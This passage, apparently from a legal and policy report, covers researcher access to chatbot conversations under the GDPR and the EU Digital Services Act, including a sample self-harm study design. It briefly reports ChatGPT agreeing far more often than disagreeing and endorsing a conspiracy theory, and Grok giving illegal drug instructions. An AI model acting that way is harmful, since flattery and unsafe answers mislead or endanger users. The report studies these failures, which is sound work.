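| Dataset | User messages flagged | Chatbot replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| WildChat | 6.1% | 5.2% |

OpenAI's filter flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies, the highest share of any chatbot, compared with 2.9% of ChatGPT's. Grok's users also wrote more flagged messages, so this doesn't show that Grok would have answered the same requests worse. The ranking also depends on the filter. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies, about twice the share that OpenAI's filter flagged and more than Detoxify flagged for any other chatbot.

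On all five services, users who wrote more toxic messages tended to get more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Some of these replies may be harmless. If a user pastes in an abusive email and asks for a translation, a filter could flag both the request and an accurate translation. Neither filter is designed to detect bad medical advice or encouragement of a delusion.

The Washington Post looked for a different problem, chatbots' tendency to agree with users. It analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations from the Internet Archive, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*. ChatGPT began about 17,500 answers with words such as "yes" or "correct", roughly ten times as many as it began with words such as "no" or "wrong". In one conversation, a user asked about Alphabet, the film *Monsters, Inc.* and a "global domination plan", and ChatGPT said the film was a disguised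 confession by a corporate New World Order.

The ratio is weak evidence of flattery, because "yes" is often the right answer. A "yes" could save the life of a user who asks whether a rash needs a doctor. Measuring flattery would require checking how often ChatGPT agreed with false claims. The film example is more worrying, though a reader can't tell whether the user believed the theory or wanted a funny reply. The conversations also probably predate OpenAI's attempts to make ChatGPT less flattering.

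About 10% of the Post's conversations involved emotions, while OpenAI has reported that fewer than 3% of messages do. The two figures may not conflict. If someone mentions her loneliness in one message out of ten, the whole conversation counts towards the Post's figure, but only that one message counts towards OpenAI's.

For comparison, *@GrokSet* (2026) collected 182,707 public threads from X in which people talked to Grok. These users knew they had an audience, so the threads are weak evidence of what people tell a chatbot in private. The threads are also hard to anonymise. The researchers replaced the users' names with codes, but anyone could search X for the text of a post and find its author.

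### Which conversations people share

People share chats that are amusing, useful or alarming. Few would share an ordinary question about a train timetable or a conversation they were ashamed of. Yan and colleagues think this selection explains ShareChat's low toxicity. The BBC saw some indexed Grok chats in which users were testing what the chatbot would say, and one chat contained detailed instructions for making an illegal drug. Nolan reports that marketers were talking about scripting conversations that mention their products and publishing them to influence search results.

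The archive is also selective, since it contains only links that it or someone else found and saved. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses both ShareChat and WildChat to study how people question a chatbot's answers. It warns that differences between the two datasets also reflect location, model version and collection method.

Shared chats, like WildChat, can show that a failure has happened, but not how often. The conversation about drugs, for example, shows that Grok's safeguards failed at least once with a real user. A shared page also shows only one conversation and probably not the chatbot's memory of the user, so it may not show why the chatbot answered as it did.

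Yan and colleagues think shared chats have a big advantage over WildChat because people who share a chat later weren't thinking about researchers while they wrote it. This makes the conversations more natural, but it also means that the users never agreed to take part in a study, which makes the legal position harder.

### When is a shared chat "manifestly made public"?

Many shared chats contain special-category data, so researchers in the EU need an Article 9 exception. The most obvious candidate is Article 9(2)(e), which allows using such data if the person concerned has "manifestly made public" the data.

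The EDPB's draft on research sets a high threshold for this exception. Researchers have to establish that the person meant to make the data accessible to the general public, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action". For social media, they should check that posts become public only when users choose this in the settings and understand what it means. Posts by a friend or relative don't count. Someone who has revealed one fact about her health has not made other facts about it public.

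One of the EDPB's examples is a private psychology institute that wants to collect health data from young adults' public social media profiles. The institute checks the platform's privacy policy and settings and finds that profiles are private unless users change this, so it can rely on legitimate interest together with Article 9(2)(e). It also pseudonymises the data, informs the users through the platform and lets them object.

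Now suppose three people have each asked ChatGPT about their own antidepressants and created a link to the conversation.

**Daniel posted his link on a public forum**, with a note recommending the answer. He probably meets the test, because his post shows that he wanted strangers to read the conversation. The researchers should still check that he isn't passing on someone else's conversation. He may also have forgotten that the conversation mentions a past eating disorder, so they would be wise to use only the answer he recommended.

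Sofia sent her link to a friend, which doesn't meet the test. Anyone with the address could open the page, but she meant only one person to read it. If the friend then posted the link on a forum, the exception still wouldn't apply, because someone other than Sofia would have made the conversation public.

**Tom ticked the "discoverable" box in June 2025 without understanding it.** This is the hardest case, but the exception probably doesn't apply. The EDPB's test depends on what Tom intended and knew, and the threshold is high enough that doubt about either probably rules the exception out. There is doubt here even though he made an active choice, as the users in the psychology example did, and the text below the box mentioned web searches. Willison argues that users needed to understand quite a lot about links and search engines to make sense of the option, and that many people click through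 such windows without reading. OpenAI concluded that people were sharing things by accident. The case for using Grok chats is weaker still, because Grok's users didn't get this warning.

A researcher who finds three addresses in the Internet Archive usually can't tell which is Daniel's. Yan and colleagues considered searching social media for links but decided this would be too hard on a large scale. Their approach gave them far more conversations, but a European team that copied it would have no public posts to show what each user intended. A team that wants to rely on Article 9(2)(e) should start from the posts and accept a smaller sample. To use anyone else's sensitive data, it would need a national research law.

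Even Daniel's post makes only his own data public, not anything he wrote about other people.

### What the draft rules on scraping imply

The EDPB's July 2026 draft on web scraping is meant for private AI developers, so it applies to safety research only by analogy. It is still the best guide to what regulators think people expect when they put something online.

In one of the EDPB's examples, users can reasonably expect scraping because the platform is open to everyone, doesn't prohibit scraping and tells them that it may happen. In another, users can't reasonably expect it because the platform blocks automated visitors and says that it doesn't allow AI developers to use their data. Shared chats fall between the two. OpenAI told users who ticked the box that their chats could appear in web searches, but not that they could end up in research datasets. The lack of a robots.txt file doesn't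 help researchers much, because the EDPB says that it doesn't amount to consent.

The EDPB suggests, as a possible safeguard, leaving out data from publicly accessible pages when the people concerned can't reasonably know the pages are public, which describes the Grok chats almost exactly. The EDPB also recommends that developers define what they need before collecting anything, avoid sites that clearly oppose scraping, and let people opt out in advance. A team studying medication advice could follow this approach by searching a few public forums for relevant links instead of downloading every archived chat and sorting them later.

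A user may have deleted the original link after reading about the incidents, even if an archived copy remains. Researchers should treat a dead link as a sign that the user no longer wants the conversation to be public, and leave that conversation out of their research.

#### Informing people nobody can contact

Researchers who collect shared chats have to inform the users under Article 14 unless an exception applies, such as when informing them would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB's scraping draft gives two examples. A developer that collects posts without direct identifiers from thousands or millions of people, going back 20 years, doesn't have to contact them individually. A developer that collects two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people has to contact each of them because it has their names and email addresses.

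Shared chats are recent, like the closed group's discussions, but the pages normally give no way to contact the user. A team could message Daniel through the forum, as the psychology institute messaged people through its platform. It has no realistic way to reach Sofia or Tom, so it would have to rely on the exception and publish a notice.

The EDPB considers it good practice for such a notice to include a searchable list of the addresses of scraped pages. For shared chats, a public list would lead strangers straight to the conversations. The team could instead offer a page where users paste in their own link to check whether the study includes the conversation and ask for its deletion.

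### Terms of service and copyright

Yan and colleagues release ShareChat for non-commercial research only and require anyone who uses it to follow each platform's terms of service. These terms often restrict scraping, and OpenAI's, for example, have prohibited automated data extraction. A researcher who breaks them could lose an account or face a claim for breach of contract. Breaking the terms wouldn't automatically make the study unlawful under the GDPR, but a ban on scraping affects what users can expect. The DSA gives some researchers a separate right to publicly accessible data from designated services.

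Copyright can also protect what users write, such as a chapter of a novel that its author pastes into a chat. Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works to which they have lawful access for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material. Article 7 makes contract terms that contradict this exception unenforceable. A university could therefore argue that a platform's ban on scraping can't stop it from copying openly accessible chats for analysis. The platform could reply that its ban protects its servers and its users' privacy, which have nothing to do with copyright.

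A non-profit can count as a research organisation if research is its main purpose. A lone auditor or a newspaper would have to use Article 4, which is open to everyone but lets copyright holders opt out. Both articles allow copying but not publication. An EU team that wanted to release full conversations, as Yan and colleagues did, might therefore also need permission from users whose writing is protected by copyright.

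## The right to request data from ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers request data from a company even if it is unwilling to share them. Researchers therefore do not have to rely on what users hand over or make public, as they do with donated histories, released datasets and shared links. The right applies only to services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

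The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Its press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to comply with the extra duties. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December. OpenAI said it was preparing to comply, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026), and it could face fines of up to 6% of its global revenue if it doesn't. Until the duties start, researchers can prepare their applications but can't require OpenAI to provide data.

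### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. Vermeulen and Lemoine argued in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to get web access, that it would fit this definition, as they recall in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). In its own reports, OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024. The preamble of the EU's AI Act supports the same reading, since one of its examples of a search engine is a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer.

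The Commission could have called ChatGPT a very large online platform instead, like Facebook or Reddit. But an online platform spreads its users' content to the public, whereas ChatGPT mostly writes for one person at a time. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform label would also have implied that ChatGPT's replies were somebody else's content, because the law protects platforms from liability for what their users upload. Neither category fits perfectly. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) points out that ChatGPT also has platform-like features, such as custom applications, and the Commission itself calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

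OpenAI declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU for the six months to March 2026. The number rose to 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, according to OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Both figures cover only people who use ChatGPT's search features, so its total number of EU users must be higher. Both are far above the threshold, but because they count only search users, OpenAI could argue that the designation covers only search.

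### The right to public data and the right to non-public data

Article 40 of the DSA contains two rights for researchers.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data that anyone can see in the service's interface | Data that only the company can see |
| Who can use it | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Vetted researchers, who must have an affiliation with a research organisation |
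| Who receives the request | The company | A Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA |
| Permitted purpose | Detecting and understanding systemic risks in the EU | The same, and assessing whether the company's countermeasures work |

Systemic risks are the large-scale risks that Article 34 requires designated services to assess. They include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Research on how a chatbot answers suicidal teenagers easily fits this list, but a study of whether ChatGPT writes good computer code probably doesn't.

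Article 40(12) has the lower entry requirements. Researchers must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure, but they don't need a coordinator's approval. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act data access under Digital Services Act* confirms this for non-profits. A lone auditor may also be able to use this right, since Article 40(12) mentions non-profits only as an example.

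This right covers millions of public posts on a social network, but very little on ChatGPT. Researchers could request shared links, but OpenAI could reply that a page with an unguessable address isn't publicly accessible. That argument seems right for a link sent to one friend. It is less convincing for a link posted on a forum, but researchers can already find those. Researchers who want to study ordinary conversations with ChatGPT will therefore need Article 40(4).

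### How vetted researchers apply

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which entered into force in October 2025, sets out the detailed rules. Each approval covers one project, so a team that wants to study something else has to apply again.

#### Who can apply

Every applicant must be affiliated with a research organisation, which can be a university or another body whose main goal is scientific research. The organisation must either be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research or have a public-interest mission. A small safety non-profit could qualify if it mainly does research, but probably not if it mainly campaigns. Under the regulation's preamble, researchers can prove their affiliation with an employment contract or "any other form of legal association", so an auditor who works alone might meet this requirement through a visiting position at a university.

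Applicants must also declare that they have no commercial interests relevant to the project, disclose who is funding it, and commit to making their results publicly available free of charge. A team with OpenAI funding would have to disclose the amount and might fail the independence test.

#### What the application contains

The research team describes the data it wants, why and for how long it needs them, and how it will protect them. If the data include personal data, the team must name its own legal basis under the GDPR for processing them and, for any sensitive data, the exception that allows the processing. It can submit a data protection impact assessment to show that it has assessed the risks.

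OpenAI has to publish a catalogue of its data and suggest how researchers should access each kind. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers can request data that aren't in it. Still, it will probably be the first public sign of whether OpenAI thinks it has to share conversations.

#### The two coordinators

ChatGPT's main establishment in the EU is OpenAI Ireland Limited, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the final decision. A team in Vienna can apply there directly or start with the Austrian coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and passes the application on. Starting in Austria may be easier for a team that wants to deal with a regulator in its own language.

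Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says a data request must be limited in scope, and necessary and proportionate to the research. The Irish coordinator can consult independent experts or a data protection authority before it decides. If it approves the application, it sends OpenAI a reasoned request that sets the date and conditions of access. If it rejects the application, it must give the team its reasons. It has 80 working days to do either, but can take longer if it explains the delay.

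The Digital Services Coordinator must publish a summary of each reasoned request, including a description of the data. If it ever requests ChatGPT conversations, other researchers can cite that request in their own applications.

#### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI can ask the coordinator to change a request on two grounds. The first is that it doesn't have access to the data, for example because they don't exist or because encryption prevents it from reading them. The second is that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case, OpenAI has to propose another way to meet the request.

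The coordinator then considers how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. According to the regulation's preamble, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, for instance by adding confidentiality rules, but not a ground for automatic refusal. OpenAI would therefore have trouble withholding all its conversations on the ground that they are commercially valuable.

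If OpenAI disagrees with the coordinator's decision, it can request mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and mediation can't force it to change the decision. Researchers have no right to request mediation and can join only if invited.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| OpenAI asks for changes | 15 days |
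| The coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| OpenAI asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| They finish the mediation | 40 working days |

If every step took the full time allowed, the total would be 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks. A team that applied on 4 January 2027 might then get its first data in September. An extension by the coordinator or a lawsuit by OpenAI would delay this.

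#### How access works

The coordinator decides how the researchers get the data. It can let OpenAI send them a file, or require a secure environment that OpenAI or a third party runs. The operator must give each researcher a separate login, record who accesses what, minimise the risk of unauthorised copying, and supply enough computing power for the study.

A secure environment could be a problem if OpenAI ran it and could see the researchers' questions, so a team should ask for an independent operator. The regulation offers some protection against obstruction. OpenAI can't restrict standard analysis tools unless the reasoned request says so, and it must supply documentation such as codebooks and changelogs, which people who work with exported chat histories often lack.

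### Whether the rights cover conversations

Most people use ChatGPT by talking to it, and it often answers without searching the web. Before the designation, a cross-party group in the European Parliament asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*). The Commission's press release doesn't settle these questions.

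Suppose a 16-year-old in Cork asks ChatGPT for a local helpline, and it searches the web and gives her a number. She then writes that she has been hurting herself and doesn't want to call anyone, and ChatGPT replies without searching. The second reply matters much more for her safety, but OpenAI could more easily claim that it is outside the designation.

#### The case that only search is covered

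The legal definition of a search engine concerns searches of websites, and a reply the model writes from its training alone involves no such search. Similarly, the example in the AI Act's preamble treats a chatbot as a search engine only to the extent that it searches the web.

OpenAI's user figures also support the reading that the designated search engine does not include conversation. A company spokesperson confirmed that its EU figures cover only the use of search in ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS. If conversation were included, OpenAI would presumably have to count everyone who uses it.

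The Commission has designated parts of services before. It designated WhatsApp for Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers, and Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging. Stan cites a Politico report that the new designation leaves ChatGPT's conversations largely uncovered. In its example, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

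#### The case that chat is a related system

Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", including algorithmic systems, and from the way people use the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that chat is such a system. In its press release, the Commission also claims investigative powers over "any related system", though only "where applicable".

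ChatGPT's search function is hard to separate from the rest of the chatbot. Users type into the same box for both, and the same model can answer with or without a search. The model often determines whether to search, and in Amani and colleagues' test GPT-5.3 usually didn't. If the DSA covers ChatGPT only when it searches, OpenAI could reduce what the law covers by training a model to search less often, which lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended.

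The WhatsApp and Snapchat comparisons are also weaker than they look. The Commission left private messaging out because the DSA's preamble excludes it from the definition of an online platform, since people who write to a fixed group aren't addressing the public. That reason has no bearing on whether a model that writes search results is a related system when it writes other replies.

Article 40(4) allows access only for research on systemic risks or the company's countermeasures, but it doesn't expressly confine requests to data from one function. Even if chat isn't a related system, a researcher could argue that some chat data are needed to understand the risks of search.

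| Conversation | If only search counts | If chat is a related system |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT searches the web for every answer | In reach | In reach |
| It searches for some answers, as in the Cork example | The answers with a search, and perhaps the messages needed to understand them | The whole conversation |
| It never searches | Out of reach, except perhaps as a comparison | In reach |

The broad reading fits Article 34 better, mainly because separating the two functions makes little sense when one model does both. But no coordinator or court appears to have ruled on it, and a court could find that the Commission needed to designate chat separately to include it. A careful team would therefore write an application that works under either reading. For example, the team could ask whether ChatGPT answers young people more safely when it searches the web. This question is about the search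 function, but answering it also requires seeing replies that involved no search.

### What data researchers can request

Neither Article 40 nor the delegated regulation contains a closed list. The regulation's preamble gives examples, which it describes as current and open to change. They include:

- profile information and individual users' histories of what they saw and did
- interaction data, such as comments
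- data on recommendations and personalisation
- results of tests on new features before release
- data on content moderation, including changes to automatic filters

The examples of data that researchers can request come from social networks and online shops, and none mentions a chatbot's replies or a user's prompts. But a history of what a user saw is fairly close to a log of replies, and a prompt is a kind of interaction. The examples of testing and moderation data apply directly to chatbots. A team could request the results of an experiment in which OpenAI compared two ways of answering users in crisis, and learn a lot without reading any conversations.

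#### Sensitive data

For requests under Article 40(4), recital 30 of the delegated regulation largely settles which exception under Article 9 of the GDPR the company can use. According to the recital, the company has a legal basis for providing the data because the DSA requires it to, and the regulation meets the requirements of the Article 9 exception for substantial public interest. OpenAI might dispute the second point, because recitals aren't binding. But the wording shows that the Commission expected some requests to include sensitive data.

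The exception in recital 30 applies to the company. Under recital 15, researchers have to rely on a public-interest task or legitimate interest and, for sensitive data, on the exception for substantial public interest or the one for research; the recital does not list consent as an option.

#### Confidential communications

The delegated regulation has no clause on private messages. Other EU law protects the confidentiality of communications, particularly the ePrivacy Directive, which restricts who may read messages that people send one another. That directive probably doesn't apply to ordinary chatbot conversations, because EU law treats messaging services as carrying exchanges between people, and only one side of a chat with ChatGPT is a person. Group chats look much more like messaging because several people also talk to one another, so a research team would be wise to leave them out of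 its request.

Ordinary chats still have some protection. People have a fundamental right to privacy, and many tell a chatbot things they would never put in a message to a friend. Under Article 9 of the delegated regulation, the coordinator must consider users' rights and interests when it sets the conditions of access. The law therefore seems to treat confidentiality mainly as a reason for stricter conditions. But a court might decide that a request for thousands of complete private conversations was disproportionate, however secure the environment.

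### A sample application: self-harm and minors

Suppose a psychology department in Vienna wants to know how ChatGPT answers users under 18 who mention self-harm, and whether its answers are safer when it searches the web. Article 34 covers risks to minors and to mental well-being. The department also wants to check whether OpenAI's safeguards work, which Article 40(4) allows. It relies on its public task and on national research law as the legal basis for processing the conversations.

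The team asks for 2,000 conversations in which ChatGPT answered a message about self-harm, 1,000 where it searched the web first and 1,000 where it didn't. If ChatGPT answers badly in about 30% of each group, the team can measure the difference between the two groups' rates to within about 4 percentage points.

| Data | Why the team needs them | How it limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The message about self-harm, the reply and the 20 messages before it | To judge whether the reply was safe | OpenAI removes names, contact details and uploaded files first |
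| The full conversation in 100 cases from each group | To see whether replies get worse over time | Only two trained clinicians read them |
| Whether ChatGPT searched, and which sources it cited | To compare the two groups | No other browsing data |
| The user's age group | To separate younger from older teenagers | Two bands, 13–15 and 16–17 |
| Model version and week | To compare releases | No exact times |
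| Filter scores, and what the safeguards did | To see whether OpenAI's system noticed the danger | No details of how the filter works |
| Results of OpenAI's tests of crisis responses | To check whether the company chose the safer version | Totals only |

The last two rows help even if the coordinator refuses to share any text. The team should put them in a separate part of the application, so that a dispute over conversations doesn't delay everything else.

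OpenAI's filter would select the conversations, so the team also has to find out what the filter misses. The team should ask for a few hundred conversations that scored just below the filter's threshold, rather than a random sample. If one conversation in 200 mentions self-harm, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about five. The team would still miss cases that the filter scored very low, and should say so when it publishes.

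The team works in a secure environment run by an independent operator. The language model that helps with grading runs inside that environment, so no text goes to an outside company. The team exports only totals, after a check that they don't single anyone out. Before starting, it agrees with OpenAI on what to do if a recent conversation suggests that a child is in immediate danger. It also consults young people who have recovered from a similar crisis. Its clinicians get support, because reading hundreds of these conversations is hard.

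#### Where the application could fail

The biggest risk is that OpenAI could limit the request to conversations in which ChatGPT searched. The team would answer that it needs the other conversations as a comparison to measure the effect of searching. If the team lost that argument, it could still study how ChatGPT answers when it searches, but not whether searching helps.

The coordinator might also ask why the team can't use donated histories or test prompts. Under the regulation's preamble, researchers have to justify requesting data that are available elsewhere. The team has a good answer, because the main donation studies include only adults, and a test prompt can't show what a frightened 15-year-old writes.

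OpenAI could say that it doesn't have some of the data. It may not know which users are under 18, and it may no longer have conversations that users deleted. If its system only estimates age, the team would see the minors it classified correctly but miss those it classified as adults, who may be getting less protective answers. To help find them, the team could ask for a sample of accounts with an estimated age close to 18.

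Trade secrets are a smaller problem, since the team doesn't want the filter's design. The hardest objection is ethical, because these are children who believed they were talking in private, and neither they nor their parents agreed to the study. A coordinator that took this objection seriously could approve the short extracts and refuse the full conversations. *DelusionEval* found that long conversations made other models' answers less safe, but the team would then be unable to check whether the same is true of ChatGPT.

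### Other chatbots

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot with its own designation under the DSA, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The DSA also covers some other chatbots because they are part of a designated service. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that, before ChatGPT's designation, the Commission had taken the view that the DSA can cover a large AI model built into a designated service.

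| Chatbot or feature | Where the DSA rights probably apply | Where they probably don't |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | On X, including its public replies | Its separate website and app |
| Google's AI features | AI answers in Google Search | The separate Gemini app |
| Microsoft Copilot | AI answers in Bing | The separate Copilot app |
| Meta AI | On Facebook and Instagram | Its separate app, and private chats on WhatsApp |
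| Claude, DeepSeek, Replika, Character.AI | Nowhere at present | Everywhere |

The evidence is strongest for Grok and Google. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. That project covers a designated search engine's answers, not long private conversations, so it doesn't settle the dispute over chat.

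Grok is the only chatbot in the table for which Article 40(12) offers a lot of material, because its replies to posts on X are public. For Meta AI, access may differ within one app, since a public reply under an Instagram post is easier to reach than a private exchange with the assistant.

The last row of the table shows a serious gap. Much of the evidence on emotional dependence comes from Replika and Character.AI, but the Commission can't designate a service with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Even a very popular companion app might not count as an online platform or a search engine if it neither let users publish anything nor searched the web. Claude could qualify as a search engine if enough Europeans used its web search.

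### The AI Act and British law

The EU's AI Act gives researchers no comparable right. The Commission's AI Office can demand information from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and appoint independent experts to help. Researchers can't start such an evaluation themselves, and it would concern the model more than its users' conversations. An expert testing a model for the AI Office might find that it gives dangerous advice about self-harm, but wouldn't learn how often teenagers receive that advice.

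In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government make rules requiring online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety, but it doesn't appear to have made any yet. The rules could apply to services under the Online Safety Act, which covers search services and services where users share content with each other. They might therefore face the same dispute over whether a chatbot's conversations are part of its search service.

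British researchers can probably use the EU route. The delegated regulation provides for data transfers outside the EU, and a foreign university could apply directly to the Irish coordinator. Its research would have to address risks in the EU, so a team in Leeds could request the conversations of Irish teenagers but not British ones.

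## How researcher access under the Digital Services Act has worked so far

Researchers cannot yet use these rights to study ChatGPT, because OpenAI's duties start only around the turn of the year. The nearest evidence comes from social networks and other search engines, where researchers have had some success with public data. They have been able to request non-public data since 29 October 2025, but by mid-September 2026 no regulator had approved a request.

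### Many plans, few applications

The Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) collected answers from 116 researchers before the access right took effect. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next*, 103 of them planned to apply within the first 12 months and expected to submit 602 applications in total. The regulator was then responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services.

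Far fewer applications arrived. Germany's coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), told its advisory board in late January that it had received nine. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) gives a total of 49 for the whole EU by 19 May. If applications had come in at an even pace, the researchers in the survey alone would have submitted about 330 by then. Most of the 49 sought data from social networks, and their topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features.

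Part of the gap is probably due to ordinary optimism. The survey also counted applications rather than projects, and a team needs a separate application for each service, so a researcher who drops a comparison of five platforms lowers the total by five.

None of the 49 applications seems to have led to any data by the autumn. In June, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note for companies by the law firm Matheson, reported that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data for researchers. On 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that no coordinator had approved a request for non-public data, according to notes in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026). The normal limit of 80 working days, counted from filing, had passed by about 10 September even for an application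 that arrived on 19 May.

Weller's account suggests that one reason for the delay is that coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they consider approval. The number of refusals among the 49 is unknown. The Commission planned to publish general details only of successful applications, so the public learns about a refusal mainly when the applicants describe it.

### A refusal on five of seven criteria

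*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how the pair and a colleague asked TikTok for data. The team was made up of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, and two of the three had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams may have helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Some of the data they requested was public but hard to get through TikTok's own research tool. The rest was internal, such as posts that users had reported and the guidelines for enforcing TikTok's rules.

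They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish coordinator refused on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. Goanta and Iamnitchi list five of the seven criteria as failed, so the application presumably met the other two.

| Criterion | Result | What a team asking for ChatGPT conversations could do |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Failed | Supply the proof in English or Irish |
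| Independence from commercial interests | Failed | Explain it for each member, including any work for AI companies |
| Disclosure of funding | Presumably met | List every source, including free use of a company's models |
| Data security and confidentiality | Failed | Have the university's security and data protection officers help write this part |
| Need for the data and the period requested | Failed | Justify each type of data and each month separately |
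| Research on systemic risk | Presumably met | Name the risk in Article 34 that the study concerns |
| Free publication of results | Failed | State which totals, labels and examples the team will publish |

All three team members worked full time at universities, but their first and most avoidable failure was sending documents in a language that the Irish regulator doesn't accept. The whole procedure came under Irish law, and the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion. The team had also wrongly assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply because it had applied in the Netherlands. A psychology department in Vienna that starts with the Austrian coordinator would be in the same position, so it should prepare an English file from the start.

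Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They wrote the application like a grant proposal, but the regulator needed one that could withstand a court challenge. They now see it as the university's application, led by a researcher, and think it needs lawyers, security staff and the data protection officer from the start. They also applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance in February 2026, so later applicants should do better. One refusal doesn't show how strict the regulator will be with a well-prepared team.

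### AlgorithmWatch and Google's AI Overviews

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, made the request that comes closest to a chatbot study. It concerns AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates and places above its links to websites. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that people who read a summary may never visit the newspapers and other sites that supplied the information, and that those sites could then lose the income they need to survive.

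AlgorithmWatch asked Google for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI overview. It sent the request to Germany's Digital Services Coordinator in the first week of the new rules. The group had also run its own tests. In September 2025, several overviews still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, months after he had left office, although Google had said that it wouldn't show overviews on political topics. Later tests produced fewer political overviews, but AlgorithmWatch couldn't tell whether Google had changed the product because of a complaint from the group and its allies or for some other reason.

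Accounts conflict on whether AlgorithmWatch had received vetted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that it was already using its access. Weller said twelve days later that nobody had been approved, and AlgorithmWatch itself describes a request but doesn't mention any data. Most likely, the group had applied and was still waiting. Google's EU services fall under the Irish coordinator, so a favourable opinion from Germany wouldn't have been enough for access.

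The wait is discouraging because AlgorithmWatch's request is modest. It asked for click counts, which Google could supply without revealing what any individual had searched for. A team that wants the text of conversations about self-harm will have much more to justify. AlgorithmWatch's request will also test whether a non-profit outside a university can qualify as a research organisation, which matters to safety groups.

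This was AlgorithmWatch's second attempt. It had submitted its first request, about chatbots and the June 2024 European Parliament elections, on 17 February 2024, the day it expected the right to take effect. The detailed rules came into force 20 months later, long after the elections.

### Public data

Researchers have more experience with requests for public data under Article 40(12), and the results depend heavily on the company. According to conference notes by Bruns, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The notes draw on the DSA40 Access Tracker, where researchers report their own results. People with bad experiences may be more likely to report them, though that wouldn't explain the difference between X and TikTok.

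Approval doesn't guarantee usable data. Goanta and Iamnitchi asked for some public posts through the procedure for non-public data because they found TikTok's research tool "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, based partly on the same tracking project, describes inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data. Some companies also ask applicants for information that Article 40 doesn't require.

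#### Fines and findings

The European Commission enforces these duties against the largest services. In October 2025 it announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had broken them. It said the companies' burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A company can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a decision.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, calls this the Commission's first non-compliance decision under the Act. The three breaches concerned misleading blue checkmarks for paying users, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and researchers' access to data. On access, the Commission objected that X's terms banned eligible researchers from scraping public posts and that its application process created unnecessary barriers for them. AliExpress, the Chinese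 online shop, avoided such a decision on data access by making commitments that the Commission accepted.

These cases show that the Commission will punish a company for obstructing research, but that doing so can take years. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later, by which time a research team's two-year grant would have run out.

#### Going to court

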